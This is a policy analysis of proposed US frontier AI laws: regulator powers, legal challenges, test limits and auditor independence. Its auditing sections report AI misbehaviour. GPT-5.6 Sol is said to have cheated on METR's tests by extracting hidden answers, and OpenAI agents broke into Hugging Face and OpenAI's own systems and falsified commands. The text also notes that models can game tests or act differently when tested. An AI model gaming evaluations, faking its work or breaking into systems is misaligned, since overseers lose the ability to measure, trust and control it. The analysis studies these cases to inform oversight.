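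Obernolte said in September that leaders could combine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. A package with both the AI Security and Innovation Act and the July FRONTIER text would create a testing center in NIST and a regulator outside it. But the center's confidentiality clause could keep useful evidence from the regulator unless someone rewrote the clause first.

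The Senate has less of this problem because its Commerce Committee covers both NIST and consumer protection. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 bill to create an AI safety office in the Commerce Department, went to that committee. Senators could still disagree about whether to choose NIST, but the committee would keep control of the bill either way.

A select committee could bring the House's work together, and Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Those leaders would have the same reason to resist putting the regulator in an agency that another committee oversees, even if that agency had the best testers.

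## How much rulemaking power should the regulator have, and would courts uphold it?

Congress has to decide which rules to write itself and which to leave to the regulator. A detailed statute could be out of date within months. Broad powers let the regulator update the rules as the technology changes, but they also give careless officials more room to make mistakes and developers more grounds to sue.

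### Four degrees of power

The most cautious approach is for Congress to fix the duties in the statute and let officials only recommend changes. Congress could instead let the regulator update definitions, such as the amount of computing that brings a model under the law. A regulator that sets binding safety standards has more power, because it decides what a developer must do to comply. An emergency power lets an official stop a particular model, usually for a limited time, without writing a rule first.

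Most of the bills combine several of these powers. The table gives their key verbs where the wording is public.

| Degree of power | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Duties fixed in the statute | December 2024 Senate bill: Commerce "shall submit to Congress recommended changes" to the definition of a covered model. 2025 testing bill: the Energy Department "shall establish" a testing program, but only Congress can change which systems it covers |
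| Updating definitions | July FRONTIER text: the regulator "may by regulation increase" the coverage thresholds. AI Kill Switch Act: DHS updates the definitions every year |
| Binding safety standards | July FRONTIER text: the regulator "shall issue" rules setting "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. SAFE AI Act: CAISI can require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" |
| Emergency power | July FRONTIER text: the Commerce Secretary "may issue an emergency order". AI Kill Switch Act: DHS can order a slowdown or shutdown. SAFE AI Act: "targeted emergency authority". Anthropic's draft: Commerce can only ask a judge |

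The quotations come from the July House text, the 2024 congressional bill, Congress.wiki's copy of the testing bill and, for the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The MONITOR Act's announcement includes no wording to compare. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, CAISI would have written only voluntary security standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

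Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want officials to write as few of the detailed rules as possible. King likes that the Commerce Department would set the criteria for licensing auditors and otherwise intervene only if a catastrophe were imminent. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "freezing" a perfect set of rules won't work and that competing verifiers would adapt faster. In September, a coalition of 20 organizations asked senators to have the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards instead (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). It argued that companies had broken the public's trust too often to write their own rules.

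Freedman's point about frozen rules also supports giving a regulator rulemaking power, since an agency can change a rule without waiting for Congress. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* praised House members for turning a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. That is fast for Congress, but the bill still wasn't law more than four months later.

### A limit on how fast models improve

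The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI the broadest power in any of these bills, letting it limit the growth of AI capabilities and require human oversight. The limits could also apply to the inputs to development, presumably including computing. The sponsors' announcement of 19 November mentioned civil penalties and emergency authority but not this power.

If CAISI could only require a company to set a bound of its own choosing, Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, might set one so high that it never had to slow down. Letting CAISI dictate the bound, however, would give a small testing center control over the speed of a major industry.

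A bound on capabilities would target the danger most directly, but it needs a reliable measure. Suppose CAISI lets the scores of Calder's models on a test of biological skills rise by at most ten points every six months. Calder's January model scored 40%, and its July model scores 62%. Calder learned the July score only after training the model, when it had already broken the limit. CAISI could reduce this problem by making Calder test the model every week during training and pause when it reached 50%. But a ten-point rise may reflect a much larger gain in skill at one end of the scale than at the other, and a company could train a model to do badly on the test.

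Calder can plan its computing in advance, so a limit on inputs is easier to follow. But developers also get more from the same computing each year. If Calder doubles its computing while its methods become three times as efficient, it has the equivalent of six times as much. To hold that increase to fourfold, CAISI could let computing grow by only a third. If efficiency instead improved 5.3 times, the fastest rate in the range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, Calder would have to cut its computing by about a quarter. CAISI would need a good estimate of efficiency to choose a sensible limit, and the companies would hold much of the evidence.

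A human oversight requirement could also limit speed. Suppose an engineer must review every change that Calder's models make to its training code. At 10,000 changes a week and 200 reviews per engineer, Calder needs 50 reviewers. If its models become ten times as productive, it must find 500 reviewers or slow down. The limit would tighten as AI did more of the work, which is presumably what the sponsors would want. But 200 reviews in a 40-hour week allows only 12 minutes for each, and tired engineers might approve changes they didn't understand, so CAISI would have to check the quality of the reviews as well as their number.

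### Amodei's speed limit

In his outline of 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a simpler rule to slow the same process. A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping build its successor, as part of what he called a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. According to Common Dreams, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

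Suppose Calder needs each new model to build the next one. If the work takes 120 days, Calder can produce about three generations a year. A 90-day wait reduces that to fewer than two. If AI later cuts the work to ten days, the wait slows Calder far more, from 36 generations a year to fewer than four. But the wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a company could make larger jumps.

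Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said the outline would still let progress accelerate dramatically. He is right if each generation brings a large improvement. Congress could lengthen the wait, but even a short one would give evaluators some time with a model before that model affected the development of the next one.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, objected more broadly that scientists don't know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They argued that regulating models case by case could therefore give dangerous companies a "stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for Amodei's safety thresholds, which depend on tests. It matters less for the waiting period, which officials can enforce by checking dates.

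Congress could write a 90-day wait into statute and leave officials little discretion. CAISI's power would be more flexible, since the agency could lengthen the wait if 90 days proved too short, but that power would also be easier to misuse and to challenge in court. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to set a minimum wait and let the regulator extend it up to a stated maximum.

Charlie Bullock agreed with many of Amodei's ideas but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice. The only federal bill the company had promoted, its October draft, did not include them. Amodei said advocating for these measures would be among his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying next year will be better evidence of its position than the outline.

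### How long it takes to write a rule

Every regulation under the July FRONTIER text would have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its reasons, lets anyone submit comments, responds to the important ones, and publishes a final rule. The White House normally reviews significant rules before the agency proposes them and again before it finalizes them. A developer can then ask a court to set the final rule aside, for example because the agency ignored a serious objection.

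Rulemaking usually takes much longer than the bill allows. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. The fastest took about a year.

The July text gives the new Under Secretary 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules. If the staff take 60 days to write a proposal, the White House takes 30 to review it, and the public has 45 to comment, 45 days remain to read the comments, revise the rule and get it through a second review. Officials might manage that by copying existing industry practice, but they would struggle to decide how much risk is acceptable. If they missed the deadline, someone could sue to make them act, though a court would normally set a new deadline rather than write the rule.

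Congress can save time by authorizing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered all the comments. Agencies can sometimes issue one without that authorization if they have good cause to skip the usual steps, but courts read that exception narrowly. In October 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim rules on security at high-risk chemical plants. The department published them in April 2007, so an agency can meet a six-month deadline when the statute permits an interim rule.

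A sunset, or expiry date, can make a hurried or unusually broad power more acceptable. If CAISI's power to limit the pace of development ended after three years, Congress would have to review how the agency had used it before renewing it. The risk is that the power could lapse, as the chemical plant rules did in 2023. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping existing limits in force for another year while it debated the renewal.

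The regulator could also adopt an industry standard instead of writing its own. Since 2008, federal law has made a private toy safety standard mandatory, and revisions to it take effect automatically unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects. The July FRONTIER text is looser, requiring each developer's safety framework to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" practices. AI has no standard as settled as the one for toys, and most of the people best qualified to write one work for the companies it would bind. Giving an official the power to reject weak revisions would therefore be an important safeguard.

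### Who interprets the statute

Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, in which case a judge checks that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its choices. Judges still give weight to an agency's factual findings, such as a finding that a test predicts real danger.

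Suppose the Under Secretary issues a rule under the July FRONTIER text requiring every developer's framework to forbid the release of any model that saves a skilled attacker more than a month. Calder sues. The government points out that the bill calls for "minimum requirements" for frameworks and requires the rules to address, "at a minimum", everything a framework has to contain, including how the developer identifies its risk thresholds. Calder replies that officials can make it explain its thresholds but can't choose them. It also cites the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

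A judge could reasonably accept either argument, and the Under Secretary's own interpretation would not settle the question. If Congress wants officials to set maximum levels of risk, it should add a sentence that expressly lets them do so.

The bill also has a smaller drafting error. It repeatedly refers to definitions by letter, although they are numbered. "Subsection (l)" evidently means the twelfth definition, "frontier model", because *l* is the twelfth letter. A court would almost certainly read it that way, but correcting the references would remove a possible argument for a developer's lawyers.

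### Decisions of great economic importance

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance.

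The doctrine most threatens regulators who rely on laws that Congress wrote for something else. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June were vulnerable for this reason. A bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued, Lau and colleagues reported. Because the Commerce Department has lifted the controls, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

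A new AI statute would give the regulator a stronger legal position. If the SAFE AI Act expressly let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities, Calder could hardly claim that Congress hadn't considered the question. Calder would have a better case if CAISI relied on a vague reference to "inputs" to restrict how many engineers the company hired or how much electricity it bought. Congress could avoid that dispute by listing the inputs CAISI may restrict.

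### How much power Congress can give away

Even when Congress clearly grants an agency power, it must give some guidance on how to use it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a program in which the Federal Communications Commission makes telecommunications companies pay to subsidize phone and internet service. By six votes to three, the justices kept the long-standing test, under which Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. They looked for a general policy and limits on the agency's power. Since 1935, the Court has not struck down a statute for giving an agency too little guidance.

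The July FRONTIER text should pass this test. Under it, auditors would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds only for stated reasons, such as inflation or better hardware. That guidance leaves difficult judgments to officials, but courts have accepted much vaguer instructions, such as to regulate in the "public interest".

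The National AI Charter Act is more vulnerable in court, because its undefined term "AI company" could leave officials to decide which businesses need permission to exist. The SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of development also needs a stated purpose. For example, Congress could tell CAISI to keep development slow enough for evaluators to finish testing one model before a company builds the next. That would help in court and give CAISI a reason to lift a limit once testing caught up. Since three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, drafters would be wise to give the regulator more guidance than current doctrine requires, in case the Court becomes stricter.

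### Fines and the right to a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial because the agency was seeking civil penalties for fraud, a type of claim that courts have long heard.

It's less clear whether an AI developer would have the same right to a jury trial. Breaking a safety framework has no close equivalent in older law, and in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court let an agency impose fines without a jury for violations of new workplace safety rules. But the Court read that decision narrowly in *Jarkesy*, and a developer accused of filing a misleading safety report could argue that the charge resembles fraud.

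The July FRONTIER text mostly avoids the problem, because the US Attorney General or a state attorney general would have to sue for the audit and reporting penalties. A jury could decide whether Calder broke the law, and a judge could then set the fine. Suing is slower than letting the regulator fine Calder directly, but it greatly reduces the risk of collecting $100 million and having to return it. *Jarkesy* concerns monetary penalties, so it would not stop the Commerce Secretary from ordering Calder to suspend a model.

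### Power in private hands

Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives public power to a private body rather than an agency. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Congress can use private experts if a government agency has real control over them. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to calculate how much money the telephone fund needed because the FCC made the final decision.

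FRONTIER's use of licensed auditors seems fairly safe from challenge under this rule, because the Under Secretary would approve their methods and they could recommend changes but not order them. The legal risk would be greater under a license for models if officials had to accept an auditor's verdict. Letting officials overrule the auditor would remove most of that risk.

The private watchdog that the White House considered in July, modeled on the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA, could have more trouble in court. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. An AI watchdog would face the same objection if it could shut down a developer on its own.

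In 2022, an appeals court objected that the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change horse racing safety rules written by a private authority. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and the court later accepted the new rulemaking arrangement. It still objected to the authority's role in enforcing the rules, though other appeals courts did not. An AI law that relies on a private body should therefore give government officials the final say over both the rules and the penalties.

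### When a stopped developer can see a judge

Under an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary would act before a developer had a full hearing. The Constitution sometimes allows this. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold-storage warehouse and hear the owner's objections afterward. The later hearing has to come reasonably soon and give the owner a fair chance to win.

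Suppose the Secretary serves Calder with a provisional order on 1 May under the July FRONTIER text. Calder would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect immediately and also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so Calder can't avoid it by building a near copy.

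Calder has until 11 May to ask for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 June. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it, but the Secretary can choose the hearing officer who runs it. The provisional order lapses on 15 June unless the Secretary replaces it. If the Secretary issues a final order on 12 June, Calder generally can't challenge the order in court until that day, 42 days after losing the use of its model.

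The judge would have to move quickly but could overturn the order only on limited grounds, for example if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Unless the judge intervened, the model would stay suspended during the case. Calder could also ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

These protections are much better than anything Anthropic had in June, but six weeks is a long time to wait for a judge. The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for judging catastrophic risk, because once they are published, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

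### Is a model speech?

A developer might also argue that its model is speech and that a license is therefore a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts almost never allow prior restraints. The developer could separately object that a mandatory safety report forces it to speak.

The best support for the idea that models are speech comes from lawsuits over encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a license to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but a different appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

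The government's best reply is that programmers read source code to learn from it, whereas nobody reads a model's billions of weights. Courts have also let the government restrict code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A model's written answers look more like speech, and users have a right to receive information. But in 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The government could easily regulate an AI agent's attack on a hospital network, because breaking into a computer is not speech, even if the agent writes code to do it.

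Even if a model counts as speech, requiring a license for it may not be the kind of prior restraint that courts usually forbid. The prior restraint cases mostly involved censors who objected to what people wanted to publish. The government could argue that it is regulating a dangerous product, not anyone's opinions. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the app's sale or closure affected speech, but upheld it because the government had a national security reason unrelated to what users posted.

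That reply is weaker when a regulator blocks a model for explaining how to make a pathogen, because the regulator is then objecting to the content of the model's answers. The government would probably have to prove that it had a compelling reason, which preventing mass deaths clearly is, and that it had restricted as little speech as possible. The July FRONTIER text excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, which would help show that the restriction was narrow. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily blocked a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but the case is a limited precedent because the government dropped it after similar information appeared elsewhere.

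The case could depend on the licensing procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt court review of a ban. A licensing rule that required Calder to prove its model was safe, with no deadline for the regulator to answer, would fail that test if courts applied it to AI. The American AI Security Act would do better on speed because its review lasts at most 60 days. FRONTIER puts the burden of proof on the government, but its delay before court review would be a weakness.

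A written report is plainly speech, so a company can object to mandatory reports on First Amendment grounds even if courts don't treat models as speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The government can cite *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A test result fits that description fairly well, but Calder would have a better case if the law made it publish a statement that a model poses an unacceptable risk to humanity, which is closer to an opinion.

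### Drafting a law that can survive

The largest legal risk in a licensing bill is that an official with no clear standard could delay a decision indefinitely. Congress could reduce that risk by providing a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing the most dangerous models.

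Anthropic's draft is the least likely to be struck down as a prior restraint, because a judge would have to approve any order before it took effect. A brief, immediate suspension followed by a judge's review would carry a little more legal risk but would stop a dangerous model sooner. The judge could see classified evidence in private, and the suspension would stay in force until the ruling unless the government caused a delay.

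Congress could require developers to publish test results but report their broader judgments about risk to the regulator in confidence. Courts are more comfortable with confidential filing, since companies already give the government a great deal of information. But the public would learn less, and the regulator could fail to act on a warning without anyone outside knowing. Publishing a short factual summary, including which tests a model failed, would preserve some outside pressure with modest legal risk.

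Congress should also include a severability clause, an instruction to courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. If a court rejected the SAFE AI Act's limit on growth, the Act's testing and incident reporting requirements could then continue. A pure licensing law would have fewer provisions left if a court blocked the license, so its drafters could add an audit requirement that would then take effect automatically. That would keep developers from going back to having no federal duties.

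## Can auditors and government testers find the dangers that matter?

A well-drafted law would still fail if inspectors missed dangerous models. Inspectors need tests that measure the danger, enough access to interpret the results, and good reason to report them honestly. Congress can improve access and honesty by deciding what developers must show and who pays the auditors. It can do much less about measurement, because testers are struggling to measure the dangers of the strongest models with existing tests.

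### Tests that no longer fit the models

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures the length of software tasks a model can handle. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

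In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
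|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The middle estimate has such a wide range because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

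If a law barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would pass under METR's standard method and fail under the other two. A regulator could choose a scoring rule in advance, but none is clearly right. When a model breaks into a test's hidden files, scoring the attempt as a failure may understate the danger, because the break-in shows some hacking skill, but scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

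METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment was reasonable, but the scores came from the company under review, and a trend is least useful for spotting the first model that departs from it.

Time horizons also measure general skill at software work, not a particular danger. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons use harmless substitute tasks, and the results may not carry over to real weapons work. Models may behave differently when they detect a test.

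Even a valid test can't prove that a model is safe. If testers send a model a million randomly chosen requests and never get dangerous help, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about three in a million (three divided by the number of trials). If customers send 100 million similar requests a day, that rate allows up to 300 dangerous answers daily. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, so they may find weaknesses that random testing would almost never reach.

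Tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, so they are more useful for a stop order, where the government has to show that a model is dangerous, than for a license that requires the developer to show that it is safe. A licensing regulator would have to accept some uncertainty to approve any model.

### What auditors can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access for auditors. With **black-box** access, an auditor can only send requests to a model and study its answers. **Grey-box** access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With **white-box** access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. **Outside-the-box** access covers the company's records, including its code, training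 data and internal test results.

Suppose Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen. An auditor with black-box access can't tell whether the model lacks the information or has been trained to withhold it. An auditor with white-box access could retrain the model to stop refusing and see what information it provides, as someone who stole the weights might. With either kind of access, the auditor would still need the company's records to learn that two of Calder's biologists were worried and that the company had skipped a second round of tests.

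*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because such access shows how a system behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can be too little for some purposes. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias may learn most of what matters from the tool's answers, but an auditor checking a model that could help build a weapon also needs to know what would happen if its safeguards failed.

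Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they want on a model without being able to copy it. The technology for this is still new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such software works on larger models, auditors who need deep access will probably have to work at the developer's offices.

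The same paper, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicating how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What it could catch | What it could miss | When it might be ready (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Already available |
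| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work, cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

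The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. AVERI promotes auditing, and some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in the field's growth. But Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody can yet perform the audits needed to catch a company that lies skillfully.

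The July FRONTIER text would give auditors access that could support an AAL-2 audit. Congress could require reports to state an assurance level, so that readers wouldn't mistake a three-week test for a thorough inspection. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Two $1 million assessments a year would cost $6 million over three years, or 0.06% of the $10 billion in AI spending that puts a company in the bill's top tier.

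### What METR learned inside OpenAI

The most detailed public example of deep access is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

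The transcripts provided evidence about the attack that questioning a finished model would not have uncovered. OpenAI had said its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a hacking test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some of the commands they appeared to run.

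Repeated visits helped too. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators then checked 100 randomly chosen agent messages against the transcripts and found that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. On the third visit, they discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

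The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions, which excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether the company's safeguards worked, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, using about $400,000 worth of free computing.

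Sol was the model behind most of the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no evidence that Sol had lied but could not rule it out.

Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another wanted an investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. These criticisms are fair if the aim was to judge OpenAI's safety as a whole. But three outsiders with good access learned a great deal in six days about what the agents did and why.

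A regular auditor would have a harder job, because nobody would have told them that an attack had happened or when. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log cases of agent misbehavior and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. If a law required such logs, auditors would at least know where to start looking.

### Who pays the auditor

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it needed the company's cooperation. It conducted the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on private information. METR said OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the test as formal oversight. In the August investigation, OpenAI could remove private information from the published report. METR said the report noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also acknowledged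 that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions.

A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because a developer couldn't punish a critical auditor by refusing to let it return. But if developers could choose their auditors, a developer could still hire a different one. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

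Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, which supports research on development programs. They put 233 under the new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

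In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. 3ie reported that the regulator decided to change its rules to make audits independent.

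The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients may slant their reports, and that a regulator can greatly reduce the problem. It doesn't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. A law that copied only the central fund might achieve less.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A second team could rerun a test of Calder's model, but it couldn't check in the same way whether an auditor was right that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. Random assignment would also be less useful with only a few developers and qualified auditors. Most importantly, Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose to misreport it, whereas an honest AI auditor might miss the danger.

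Paying auditors from a central fund would be fairly easy to adopt. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had two $1 million assessments, the fund would need $12 million a year. Having a second team repeat a quarter of them would add $3 million. Developers could cover the total through fees set by law, as long as they couldn't choose which auditor received the money.

### Auditors who check other auditors

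After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the work of financial auditors, but still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits. The board reported that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms were worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025.

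Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these rates don't apply to all audits. The PCAOB (2026) also notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. But investors had relied on the deficient audits, and without inspections they would have had little way to know the evidence was missing.

The most recent inspections of audit firms by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also raise doubts about the inspectors. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, the deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that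 the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 17%, and criticizes the board for not explaining the much larger drop.

Ellis (2026) reported that the board's leadership was replaced and its budget cut at the time, under pressure from the Trump administration. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Inspectors may have become more lenient, or the big firms may have improved, and outsiders can't easily tell which. An AI regulator that licensed auditors could face the same suspicion of leniency after a change of president.

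Financial auditors also have an easier task than AI auditors. They mostly examine past transactions, using accounting rules that the profession has refined for decades, so an inspector knows what evidence the auditor should have collected. An AI auditor has to predict harms that may never have happened, with no agreed list of evidence to collect. Inspectors might therefore fail to notice that an AI auditor ran the wrong test, even if they would catch one who skipped a test.

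### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do some of the plane's certification work on its behalf. The committee concluded that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had concealed information about MCAS, a flight-control system involved in both crashes (Plane & Pilot, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS (Claims Journal, 2020).

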